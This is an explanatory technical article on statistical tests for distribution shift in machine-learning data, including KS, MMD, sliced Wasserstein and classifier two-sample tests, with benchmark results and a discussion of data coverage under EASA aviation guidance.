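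They also applied this to the outputs of models that choose between two classes. Each model outputs two probabilities that add up to 1, so the two KS tests always give the same result. Bonferroni sets the level at 0.025, but the estimated level averaged 0.089. Dropping the duplicate test would raise the Bonferroni level only to 0.05. The remaining difference probably comes from tied values, which make KS p-values too large. The models were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees and often output the same few probabilities.

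A single unsuitable column can also determine the result of a combined test. Pullu and colleagues added artificial shifts to a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system, and tested 11 columns. Two of the columns were identifiers with about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values. Their KS distance was about 0.20 with or without a shift, while the column that had really shifted reached only about 0.06. The combined test raised an alarm at every point in the data, and the largest distance did not follow the size of the shift. The two samples also came from different positions in the data, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this difference from that of the many distinct identifiers. An engineer would have seen the problem immediately in the results for each column, but not in the combined result.

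### The evidence from "Failing Loudly"

Despite these problems, the best-known comparison, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), did not find that joint tests do much better in practice. It used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs described by 3,072 numbers each). It simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, removing images of one class, and making *adversarial* changes, which are tiny alterations chosen to mislead a classifier. Most of these shifts affected 10, 50 or 100% of the images they targeted.

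They used between 10 and 10,000 shifted images per test and repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data. One method ran a KS test on each feature with a Bonferroni correction. The other was a joint test based on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance computed from pairwise similarities of data points. They ran both on the raw pixels and on several shorter descriptions of each image. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each combination detected with 1,000 images.

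| Description of each image | Separate KS tests | Joint MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations of pixels | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Untrained neural network | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Network trained to compress images | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Outputs of an image classifier | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Separate KS tests on the ten class probabilities that a trained classifier gave each image had the best result, 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the best joint test. On raw pixels, separate and joint tests performed almost equally well. This surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the Bonferroni correction is strict with hundreds or thousands of features.

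These figures are averages over a set of shifts, most of which change individual pixels. Noise makes the values of each pixel more variable, and rotation puts ink where there was none. The premise that a shift shows in some marginal therefore held by design for much of the experiment. Adversarial changes come closer to violating this premise. Pullu and colleagues reran part of the study and closely reproduced the average detection rates for the KS and MMD tests on raw pixels. At 1,000 images, separate KS tests detected none of the adversarial shifts in the CIFAR-10 photographs, and testing the features jointly with MMD detected only 7%.

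The study also found a shift that nobody had simulated, between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which people generally treat as a random split. After the tests flagged the difference, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and many of the most distinctive images were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. A pixel-by-pixel KS test on the sixes gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni limit of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. They chose the sixes after seeing the data, but the result would easily remain significant after a further correction for ten digits. The shift appeared harmless to a digit classifier, but it shows that testing features separately can reveal real differences in data that many researchers had used for years.

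### Why learned features can reveal a joint change

The distribution of a function of several features depends on how the features vary together. In the drone example, the simplest such function is wind minus payload, both measured in standard deviations. Its variance is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between wind and payload, so its standard deviation is √0.2 = 0.45 in training and √3.8 = 1.95 in the scenario. The KS distance is zero for wind and for payload, but 0.30 for their difference. With about 40 independent flights in each sample, a KS distance of 0.30 would reach the 5% significance threshold.

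An engineer who suspects that wind and payload interact can add their difference as a feature and test it like any other. But 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and a change can also involve three or more features. A trained model already combines features in ways chosen for their relevance to the task, so its output can be tested too. If the drone's controller sets motor power according to wind plus payload, the standard deviation of its output falls from 1.95 to 0.45 in the scenario, and a KS test on the output detects the change.

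Likewise, whether an image shows a six or a zero depends on the arrangement of many pixels, and the brightness of any one pixel is weak evidence of the digit. A classifier condenses the arrangement into ten probabilities. This also reduces the number of tests from 784 to 10, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold for the KS distance from 0.102 to 0.077 with 1,000 images in each sample. However, having fewer tests cannot explain most of the gain, because the principal components and the random combinations also reduced each image to 32 numbers, and KS tests on them did no better than on raw pixels.

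The classifier's behavior on familiar images probably matters more. It usually assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so its outputs cluster tightly near 0 and 1. Even slightly damaged images can make it less certain and move many outputs away from those clusters. The KS distance depends only on the order of the outputs, so it can be large even if each output moves very little.

A learned feature cannot reveal a change it does not respond to. If the drone's controller did not respond to payload, its output would have the same distribution in training and in the scenario. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct shifts that leave any given set of shorter descriptions unchanged, but they doubt that such shifts are common unless someone creates them deliberately. DataEval describes a related failure, in which tests on a classifier's uncertainty miss inputs that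 the classifier confidently misclassifies.

Testing model outputs also gives up a main advantage of testing features separately, which is showing which features changed. For example, a shift in the predicted probability that an image is a six does not identify the pixels that changed. As a compromise, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares *Shapley values*, which divide each prediction among the input features. A shift in these values still points to a feature, but also reflects how the model uses the others.

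### Later comparisons

Whether it is better to test model outputs or raw features depends on the data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt repeated the comparison on 21 tables of ordinary data with between 5 and 370 features. With 1,000 rows, KS tests on the raw features were right 69% of the time and KS tests on the outputs of a random forest 54%, the reverse of the result for images. A table column such as wind speed usually means something on its own, unlike a single pixel. The study's one joint method, a classifier trained on all the features together to tell the two datasets apart, was right 66% of the time. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt left out MMD and similar joint tests because Rabanser and colleagues had found them no better than separate tests.

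Which kind of test detected more shifts also depended on the type of shift. When the researchers removed part of the largest class, tests on the model's outputs detected 23% of the shifts and tests on raw features detected 11%. When they kept mainly the rows that resembled the smallest class, tests on raw features detected every shift and tests on outputs detected 44%. Using both kinds of test with the estimated significance level raised overall accuracy to 75%. The researchers also showed that tests on outputs lose power as the model gets worse.

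Tests on outputs also worked well on a much larger image problem. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) compared detection methods on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, using three different networks. Their own method came first, with its largest advantage on small batches. KS tests on the class probabilities came second overall and were almost perfect for batches of 500 images or more. The winning method sets several thresholds for the network's confidence and raises an alarm if too few images in a batch exceed them. Like a KS test on an output, it tests a single learned feature, but it is far faster because it does not go back to the original data for each batch. The joint tests were at a disadvantage because they used only 1,000 reference images, to keep the computation manageable, while the KS tests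 used 49,000.

Tests on a network's internal signals can detect more shifts than tests on its final outputs. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) measured how far each image's pattern of signals in one layer of an image classifier was from the average pattern for each class, which gave ten distances per image. They then ran KS tests on those distances with a Bonferroni correction. Averaged over their datasets and over shifts such as noise, blur and rotation, these tests detected 80.4% of shifts with 1,000 images, compared with 59.2% for tests on the outputs. With 100 images, the figures were 40.7% and 24.7%. The likely reason is that the last step of a classifier discards information that does not affect the choice of class. The internal signals brought no improvement when only the proportions of the classes changed.

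For one of their networks, however, Bar-Shalom and colleagues got worse results when they ran KS tests directly on inner signals than when they ran them on outputs. The two findings are compatible if *MAGDiff* gains from summarising the signals as ten distances to familiar patterns. Testing every signal separately brings back the problem of having too many features, each of which means little on its own.

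None of these benchmarks included a shift designed to leave every raw feature's distribution unchanged, as in the example with opposite correlations. Their detection rates are good evidence that testing each feature separately finds many common kinds of shift, but not that changes in the relationships between features are rare.

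## Comparing joint distributions

A joint comparison treats each flight as one point with several coordinates, so it can detect a change in how the features depend on one another. The test case is again the drone's wind and payload, both standard normal, with a correlation of +0.9 in training and −0.9 in the scenario.

### The KS distance in two dimensions

The KS distance relies on sorting the readings. With one feature, the analyst can count the share of readings at most x or the share above x. The two shares add up to 1, so the largest gap between the training and test data is the same either way. With two features, the readings have no single order. A point (x, y) divides the plane into four quadrants, and the largest gap depends on which quadrant the analyst counts.

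Suppose half the training flights carry a heavy payload in light wind and the other half carry a light payload in strong wind. In the test scenario, every flight carries a light payload in light wind. If we compare the proportions of flights at or below a wind threshold and a payload threshold, the largest gap between training and scenario is 1, because no training flight combines a light payload with light wind. If we compare the proportions above both thresholds instead, the largest gap is only 0.5. Reversing the direction of both axes therefore halves the distance, even though the data are the same.

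In 1983 John Peacock proposed using all four quadrants and taking the largest gap in any of them. His test uses every pairing of an observed wind and an observed payload as a corner. With 1,000 flights in each sample, that makes 4 million corners (2,000²). In 1987 Fasano and Franceschini reduced the work by using only the observed flights as corners, which leaves 2,000. The distance then depends on which sample's flights are used as corners, so the usual version calculates it once with each sample's flights and averages the two results.

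In the test case, the largest gap occurs at the corner where both features are average. Flights with above-average wind and below-average payload make up 7.2% of training flights and 42.8% of scenario flights, so the distance is 0.36. The other three quadrants have gaps of the same size because the marginals are equal.

Both versions become impractical with many features. Each added feature doubles the number of regions around a corner, so ten features give 1,024 regions. The distance also depends on the choice of axes. If the developer had recorded the sum and difference of wind and payload instead, the distance for the same flights would be 0.32. The null distribution now depends on how the features are correlated, so no single table of critical values applies and the analyst needs a permutation test. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), a statistical guide for physicists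 who use machine learning, recommends other methods for multivariate data.

### Averaging over directions

*Sliced* distances average one-dimensional distances over many random directions. Each direction is a list of weights, one per feature, whose squares add up to 1. A flight's position along a direction is the weighted sum of its features. For each direction, the analyst calculates these positions for both samples and computes an ordinary KS distance or W1 between the two sets of positions. Two distributions that agree along every direction are identical, so with enough directions and data a sliced distance can reveal any shift.

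In the test case, both distances are zero along the wind and payload axes. They are largest halfway between the axes, where the standard deviation is 1.38 in one sample and 0.32 in the other. This gives a KS distance of 0.30 and a W1 of 0.85. Averaged over all directions, the KS distance is 0.17 and W1 is 0.50.

The average W1 falls quickly when the data include more features that do not change. Suppose the drone records 48 more features, all independent and with the same distribution in both samples. A random direction now gives wind and payload little weight, and the average W1 drops from 0.50 to about 0.02. With 1,000 flights per sample, two samples from the same distribution have an average W1 of about 0.06 from sampling noise alone. Grosso and colleagues warn that sliced tests are weak against changes in correlation because detection depends on whether some random directions happen to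 line up with the change.

The analyst can also choose the directions. In *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles*, Thorp, Peiris and colleagues (2024) draw a quantile-quantile plot along each principal axis of the reference sample. These axes are the directions in which the sample varies most. One of their examples is nearly the same as the drone example, with correlations of +0.75 and −0.75. Along the first axis, the second sample is much less spread out than the reference sample, so the plot is a straight line with a slope below 1.

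If the new sample has extra variation along an axis that the analyst left out, the plots won't show it. Thorp and colleagues suggest checking what share of the total variance the chosen axes explain in each sample. For the drone, the first axis explains 95% of the variance in the training data and 5% in the test scenario.

If both distributions are approximately normal, there is also a formula for the 2-Wasserstein distance that needs no slicing:

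W2² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the test case the means are equal, so the distance comes only from the spreads along the two diagonals of the plane, which have swapped. Each diagonal contributes (1.38 − 0.32)² = 1.13, so W2² is 2.26 and W2 is 1.50 standard deviations. The formula is easy to estimate because it needs only means and covariances, but it gives zero for any two distributions that share them, even if their shapes differ.

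### The maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares flights in pairs. A function called a *kernel* gives each pair a similarity. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical flights and close to 0 for flights much further apart than the width σ. If the two samples come from the same distribution, a training flight should on average be as similar to a scenario flight as to another training flight. For n training flights xᵢ and m scenario flights yⱼ, the squared MMD is

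MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (n(n−1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (m(m−1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (nm),

where the first two sums leave out the similarity of each flight to itself. With σ = 1, the average similarity in the test case is 0.417 within either sample and 0.333 between them, so the underlying MMD² is 2 × 0.417 − 2 × 0.333 = 0.167.

With a Gaussian kernel of any width, the underlying MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels lack this property. For example, if the similarity is the product xᵢ·yⱼ, MMD² is the squared distance between the means, which is zero here.

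The width determines how much data the test needs. The table gives the approximate number of flights per sample at which the average MMD² in the test case reaches the 5% threshold.

| Kernel width σ | MMD² | Flights needed per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.110 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 260 |

When σ is very small, nearly all pairs have a similarity of zero, so the result depends on the few flights that are close together. If σ is very large, the kernel is almost linear in the product xᵢ·yⱼ, and the test mostly compares means. The usual default, the *median heuristic*, sets σ to the median distance between pairs of flights in the pooled sample, which is about 1.5 here and works well.

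The Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic does not always work well. In *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, Tran and Schreuder (2025) compared points on the surface of a five-dimensional sphere with points spread through its interior. This kernel did poorly, probably because it was so wide that it blurred the sharp edge at the surface. The Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls off more slowly at long distances, did best.

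A permutation test supplies the p-value. If b of the B shuffles give an MMD² at least as large as the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

For large samples, formulas can replace the shuffling, but *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) finds that a common normal approximation for MMD is unreliable when the data has few features.

With B shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(1 + B), however large the shift. *Toscani-Fourier Distance on Probability Measures* (2026) applies MMD tests with 2,000 shuffles to sets of ten images, and several pairs of clearly different image classes all have a p-value of 0.0004998, which is 1/2,001. This value means only that no shuffle produced a difference as large as the observed one.

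### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

The *classifier two-sample test* checks whether a classifier can tell the two samples apart. The analyst labels every flight "training" or "scenario", fits a classifier on half of the flights from each sample, and measures how often it correctly labels the other half. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the number of correct answers is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses.

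The accuracy also measures the size of the shift. Suppose a classifier assigns the region A to training and everything else to the scenario, and let P(A) and Q(A) be the shares of training and scenario flights that fall in A. With equal numbers of both,

accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ (1 + P(A) − Q(A)).

The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV). For any particular classifier, TV is therefore at least 2 × accuracy − 1.

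In the test case, the best rule for telling training flights from scenario flights multiplies wind by payload, both measured from their means, and labels the flight as training if the product is positive. The product is positive on 85.6% of training flights and 14.4% of scenario flights, so the rule is right 85.6% of the time and the total variation distance is 0.71.

A weaker classifier can miss the shift. Any straight line through the origin has half of each distribution on either side, so a classifier with such a boundary is right exactly 50% of the time. The best line away from the origin would reach 65%, but logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, would not find it, because its fit depends on differences between the means, and with equal means the best coefficients are zero. Adding the product of wind and payload as a third input would raise its accuracy to 85.6%. An accuracy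 near 50% therefore shows only that this classifier, with this much training data, detected no difference.

Holding back half of the data for testing is a problem when the samples are small. With 20 flights in each sample, the classifier has only 20 flights to learn from, and it must classify at least 15 of the other 20 correctly for a significant result at the 5% level. For this reason, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) avoids the split. The method trains new models to agree with the original model on its training data but disagree with it on all the new data, then checks whether disagreeing is easier on the new data than on fresh data from the training distribution.

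If readings from one flight end up in both halves, the classifier can learn to recognise that flight, for example from a slowly drifting sensor. It will then score well above 50% even if the two samples of flights come from the same distribution. The developer should therefore keep all readings from a flight in the same half and count flights, not readings, when calculating the p-value.

### Comparisons between the tests

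Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, measured the smallest shift that each of several tests could detect, mainly to check whether machine-learning models can replace slow simulations in particle physics. They used artificial data with 5, 20 and 100 features as well as simulated particle jets, with 10,000 to 100,000 points per sample. For each kind of shift, they adjusted its size ε until the average result of the test just reached the 95% threshold, so a smaller ε means a more sensitive test. All values in the table are for 20 features and 50,000 points per sample.

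| Test | Means shifted, normal data | Means shifted, clustered data | Correlations only, normal data | Time to simulate the null distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS averaged over features | 0.048 | 0.005 | no detection | 127 s |
| Sliced KS | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 480 s |
| Sliced W1 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 313 s |
| W2² formula for normal data | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 3,821 s |
| MMD, fourth-power kernel | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 13,843 s |

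Grossi and colleagues changed only the correlations by shuffling a fraction ε of each feature's values independently of the other features. This leaves every marginal unchanged, so KS tests on separate features could not detect the shift even when all the values were shuffled. The formula for normal data was about six times as sensitive to this shift as the next best test. For shifts in the means of normal data, all five tests performed about equally. On clustered data, where each feature has several narrow peaks, the separate KS tests were far better than the rest, because moving a narrow peak slightly changes the distribution function a lot.

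Grossi and colleagues conclude that tests built from one-dimensional comparisons are usually about as sensitive as the other tests and need much less computation. The table supports this for the sliced versions, but it supports it for tests on separate features only if correlations do not matter. Their version of MMD detects only differences in the averages of products of up to four features, and they did not test the Gaussian kernel or any classifier.

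Their results for particle jets also show how much scaling matters. Two of the three features can have much larger values than the third, so they dominate any distance between unscaled points. With each feature rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the smallest detectable change in correlations fell from 0.31 to 0.05 for sliced W1, from 0.80 to 0.08 for MMD and from 0.22 to 0.006 for the normal formula.

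Tran and Schreuder ran a newer comparison with much smaller samples. They tested the sliced Wasserstein distance against MMD with three kernels and against a method that first searches for the most revealing projection. When the spread of two out of 60 features increased, the projection search did best, and the sliced distance did about as well as MMD with the Gaussian and Laplace kernels. On the sphere, MMD with the Laplace kernel did best, and the sliced distance clearly beat MMD with the Gaussian kernel. The sliced distance also needs no kernel width. Tran and Schreuder describe it as consistently strong, but in another experiment, where only the means shifted, it did worse than MMD with any of the three kernels. Using more directions narrowed the gap but took more computing time.

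No test performed best in every case in either comparison. An engineer who expects a particular kind of shift can simulate it in the training data and check which test detects it at the available sample size.

### Losing power as features are added

Kernel and distance tests lose power when most features are irrelevant to the shift. The squared distance between two flights is a sum over all features, so each unchanged feature adds random variation unrelated to the shift. Grosso and colleagues advise using MMD with few or moderately many features, or after reducing the number of features.

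In the drone test case, with the median heuristic, the average MMD² reaches the 5% threshold at about 10 flights per sample. Adding 48 independent features that don't change raises this to about 1,100. The increase is smaller when a mean shifts. If average wind rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, the number of flights needed rises from about 10 with two features to about 35 with 50. When there are many features, the required sample size grows roughly with the square root of the number of features for a shifted mean, and with the number of features to the power of 1.5 for a changed correlation between two features.

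Tran and Schreuder prove that their sliced test reliably detects any shift whose sliced distance exceeds a multiple of 1/√n, whatever the number of features, provided that the number of directions grows with n. Adding unchanged features can still push a shift below this threshold, because it shrinks the sliced distance, as it did from 0.50 to 0.02 for the drone.

A classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant features, but it needs data to do so. With 50 features, it has to find one changed pair of features among 1,225. Every method works better with more flights, or with a shorter description of each flight that keeps the relevant relationships, if someone can construct one.

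### Locating and correcting a shift in road tests

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a description for automated driving. Developers want to know whether a new version of their software drives better than the last, but each version encounters different traffic, so a better score may only reflect easier roads.

Their main dataset has about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of another vehicle cutting in. Each recording can contain up to 128 road users. A neural network compresses each recording into 64 numbers, called an *embedding*, from which a second network must reconstruct the movements. Recordings with similar traffic have embeddings that are close together. A classifier two-sample test then compares two sets of embeddings, which always come from the same version of the driving software.

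| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | Lower bound on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, same region | 53.3% | 0.07 |
| Different regions, same week | 66.5% | 0.33 |

Accuracy varied somewhat with the type of classifier and the amount of training data, but the difference between regions was always larger than the difference between weeks.

The next step locates the shift. For each recording, the method takes its nearest neighbours among the embeddings and counts how many come from each set. With no local shift, about half should come from each. The method tests every neighbourhood for a departure from half, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and merges overlapping neighbourhoods into regions. It skips this step if the classifier's accuracy is indistinguishable from chance (50%), or above about 60%, where nearly every neighbourhood would be unbalanced. For one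 pair of weeks, the regions corresponded to more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the test car slow down. An engineer can act on these findings, which a single distance does not provide.

The last step corrects the score by *reweighting*. Each recording in a region gets a weight equal to the region's share of the new data divided by its share of the old data, up to a fixed limit. Recordings outside the regions keep a weight of 1. Suppose nine of the drone's ten test flights were in light wind and missed by 0.2 m on average, while the tenth was in strong wind and missed by 1.5 m. To predict the average miss where half the flights have strong wind, the developer gives each light-wind flight a weight of 0.5/0.9 and the strong-wind flight a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is 0.85 m, but more than four-fifths of it comes from the single strong-wind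 flight.

Reweighting requires that recordings with the same embedding have the same expected score in both sets. It also requires that the old data include every condition in the new data, because reweighting cannot add missing conditions.

Lu and colleagues used the method to estimate the share of recordings with uncomfortable driving. In the cut-in data, the reweighted estimates for two later periods were within 1% of the observed values. They also applied the method to three full days of driving, with about 90,000 recordings a day, and predicted the event rates of the second and third days from the first.

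| | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on day 1, used unchanged | 1.100% | 1.100% |
| Reweighted estimate | 1.141% | 1.165% |
| Observed rate | 1.149% | 1.176% |
| Relative error before reweighting | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Relative error after reweighting | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The correction went in the right direction both times. But even if all 90,000 recordings are independent, a rate of 1.1% has a standard error of about 3% of that rate. The differences between the days could therefore be due to chance, and two predictions are not enough to show that the method is accurate to 1%.

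An experiment with artificial data gives clearer evidence, because the true shift is known. Lu and colleagues replaced 10% of a one-dimensional distribution with a narrow bump and estimated the share of values above 1.5 in the new data. The true share was 0.410. The estimate was 0.347 from the old data and 0.392 after reweighting, so reweighting removed 71% of the error. The classifier was 53.1% accurate, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.06, and the actual distance is just under 0.1.

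The same experiment compares the p-values of four tests. For the narrow bump, the p-value is about 5 × 10⁻³⁶ for the KS test, 0.012 for the classifier test, and 0.016 for the MMD and W1 tests. The KS p-value comes from a formula, but the others come from only 60 to 80 shuffles, so they cannot be lower than 1/81 ≈ 0.012 or 1/61 ≈ 0.016, and they are exactly the same for a much larger shift. The difference in p-values therefore does not show that the KS test was more sensitive. Lu and colleagues point out this limit and prefer to report the classifier's accuracy, which rose from 53.1% to 64.9% for the larger shift.

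The embedding is the weakest part of the method. Ginsberg and colleagues note that, like any compressed description, it can hide a shift. Lu and colleagues also found that the regions the method identifies depend heavily on the size of the embedding. The classifier detected the shift with 10, 64 and 128 numbers per recording, with an accuracy of 54 to 56%. But the regions found with 10 numbers had almost no overlap with those found with 64, and with 128 the method found no regions at all. An engineer should therefore look at the recordings in a region before concluding that the traffic there has changed.

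## Whether similar distributions mean the operating domain is covered

The comparisons so far are all between two datasets and don't use the limits of the operating domain. A small distance between training and test data therefore doesn't show that the data include every part of the domain (coverage) or that conditions are as common in the data as they are in operation (representativeness).

Suppose the drone meets wind speeds spread evenly from 0 to 10 m/s in training, from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s in a narrow scenario, and from 1 to 11 m/s in a shifted scenario.

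| | Narrow (4.5 to 5.5 m/s) | Shifted (1 to 11 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| KS distance from training | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| W1 from training | 2.25 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Share of scenario outside training range | 0% | 10% |
| Share of training outside scenario range | 90% | 10% |

The KS distance of the narrow scenario is 0.45 because 45% of the training winds are below 4.5 m/s and none of the scenario's winds are. Its W1 is the average of |10u − (4.5 + u)| over fractions u from 0 to 1, which is 2.25 m/s. By both distances, the narrow scenario is much further from the training data than the shifted scenario, even though all its winds are well inside the training range and a tenth of the shifted scenario's winds are stronger than any in training.

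Both distances are symmetric, meaning that swapping the two datasets gives the same number, so they can't show which dataset covers the other. The training data cover the narrow scenario, but the narrow scenario covers only a tenth of the training range.

Training and test data can have identical distributions and still leave part of the operating domain uncovered. If the domain includes winds up to 20 m/s, but the training and test winds are both spread evenly from 0 to 10 m/s, the KS and Wasserstein distances are zero even though neither dataset includes the upper half of the domain. Conversely, a test can cover the whole domain without being representative of operation. Suppose 90% of operational flights have winds spread evenly below 10 m/s and 10% have winds spread evenly between 10 and 20 m/s. A test with winds spread evenly from 0 to 20 m/s then has a KS distance of 0.4 and a Wasserstein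 distance (W1) of 4 m/s from operation.

The developer needs representative data to estimate the drone's average miss in service, but needs data covering all permitted winds to find out whether it fails in any of them. Reweighting can correct the frequencies in a test that covers the domain, but it cannot fill gaps in coverage.

### One-sided measures

The share of scenario readings outside the training range is the simplest one-sided measure, but it misses gaps within that range, such as the one at 7 °C between the training flights at around 2 °C and 12 °C.

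A density threshold can find such gaps. The analyst fits a KDE to the training data, finds the density that 99% of the training readings exceed, and reports the share of scenario readings with a lower density. For the wind examples, this share is 0% for the narrow scenario and about 10% for the shifted one. The threshold also flags the whole temperature scenario, even at the 1.8 °C bandwidth that partly filled the gap, because the curve is at 11% of its peak height at 7 °C, below the threshold of about 46%.

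The distance from each scenario reading to its nearest training reading can be computed without estimating a density. Neighbouring readings in the drone's original training sample (2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s) are 1 m/s apart, so 1 m/s is a reasonable tolerance for this distance.

| Scenario | Distances to nearest training reading (m/s) | Share beyond 1 m/s | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0% | 1 m/s |
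| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 20% | 10 m/s |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 20% | 2 m/s |

The share counts unfamiliar readings and the largest distance reflects how unfamiliar the worst one is, so the two together separate all three scenarios.

A single faulty training reading of 16 m/s would make B look fully covered. In larger samples, the developer can prevent this by using the distance to the fifth-nearest training reading instead of the nearest. When setting the tolerance from the training data, the developer should measure each reading's distance to readings from other flights, because near-identical readings from the same flight would make the tolerance far too strict.

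The developer can look for gaps in the test by running the same calculation in the other direction, placing points throughout the operating domain and measuring how far each is from the nearest test flight.

### Full ranges and empty combinations

A dataset can span the full range of every feature and still miss most combinations of features. Suppose the developer divides the permitted range of each feature into ten intervals, so that d features form 10^d cells. Ten flights can cover every interval of every feature if the first flight falls in the lowest interval of each feature, the second in the second-lowest, and so on. Checking each feature separately would then show full coverage, even though the flights occupy only ten of the 10^d cells.

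| Features | Cells | Share covered by the ten flights | Random flights needed to reach every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 29 |
| 2 | 100 | 10% | 519 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1% | 7,485 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 1.2 million |

The last column is an average, calculated for flights that are equally likely to land in any cell. It exceeds the number of cells because later flights mostly land in cells that earlier flights have already reached. When the number of flights equals the number of cells, about 37% of the cells are still empty.

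Flights that follow operational frequencies take longer to cover the domain, because the rarest cells determine how many flights are needed. It takes about 30,000 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing a combination that occurs on one flight in 10,000. Highly representative data can therefore cover the domain poorly for a long time.

The result also depends on the cell width. With five features, halving every interval multiplies the number of cells by 32, and a dataset that covered every cell may then cover only a few per cent of them. A claim of full coverage means little without the cell widths and the reasons for choosing them.

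### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA's concept paper (Issue 02, 2024) treats representativeness and coverage as separate properties and calls coverage *completeness*. The company seeking approval defines the parameters of the operating domain, and experts review the parameters' ranges and dependencies. The company also sets requirements for the completeness and representativeness of its data, then verifies that the training, validation and test sets meet them. Another objective is for the test data to cover the whole domain. Stefani and colleagues point out that the guidance does not specify how to demonstrate the necessary level of completeness.

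To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes, sized to suit each parameter, and counting the data points in each. Checking representativeness means verifying that the data are independent samples from the right distribution. EASA lists the KS test among the options for single parameters such as altitude or image brightness, but warns that such parameters may be "too shallow" for images. For images, it describes a function that rates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended distribution. The function must rate suitable datasets high and unsuitable ones low. EASA also advises choosing the technique before seeing the results, to avoid justifying a dataset after the fact.

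The KS test is a poor substitute for counting points in boxes. Suppose a dataset matches the operational wind distribution exactly, except that the strongest 5% of winds are missing. The largest gap between the two distribution functions is then 0.05. When one sample is tested against a known distribution, the critical value at the 5% significance level is about 1.358/√n, so the gap reaches it only with about 740 independent readings. A smaller dataset would usually pass the test even though it contains no readings from the strongest and most dangerous winds.

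EASA's guidance draws on *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP), a research project that ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of European Union funding. Issue 02 lists four methods from the project's interim report of 2023:

- Principal component analysis projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, and the analyst looks for clusters and empty areas in the plot.
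- Graph-based analysis works through combinations of feature values and finds which of them account for 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the data.
- Entropy-based analysis looks for regions so complex that the dataset probably contains too few examples of them.
- Sample-wise similarity analysis compares the data points of one dataset with those of another, such as training and test data.

The projection can hide gaps. If flights were spread over the surface of a sphere in a three-feature space, they would fill a disc when projected onto two dimensions, and the plot would not show that the sphere is hollow. The method also treats an evenly filled plot as the ideal, but representative data cluster around the conditions that are more common in operation. EASA (2024), in slides from a July 2024 conference, called the balance between representativeness and diversity delicate and noted a lack of tools designed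 to assess completeness and representativeness.

The project's final results did not fill that gap. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed more than 80 references. They tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then larger ones, and finally aviation data. The methods gave useful results for tables and images, but not for numerical descriptions of speech. No method could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors, and experts had to interpret every method's results carefully. Belkacem and colleagues conclude that no single tool is sufficient. They recommend specifying the data in advance from the operating domain, then using the trained model's behavior to find what is still missing.

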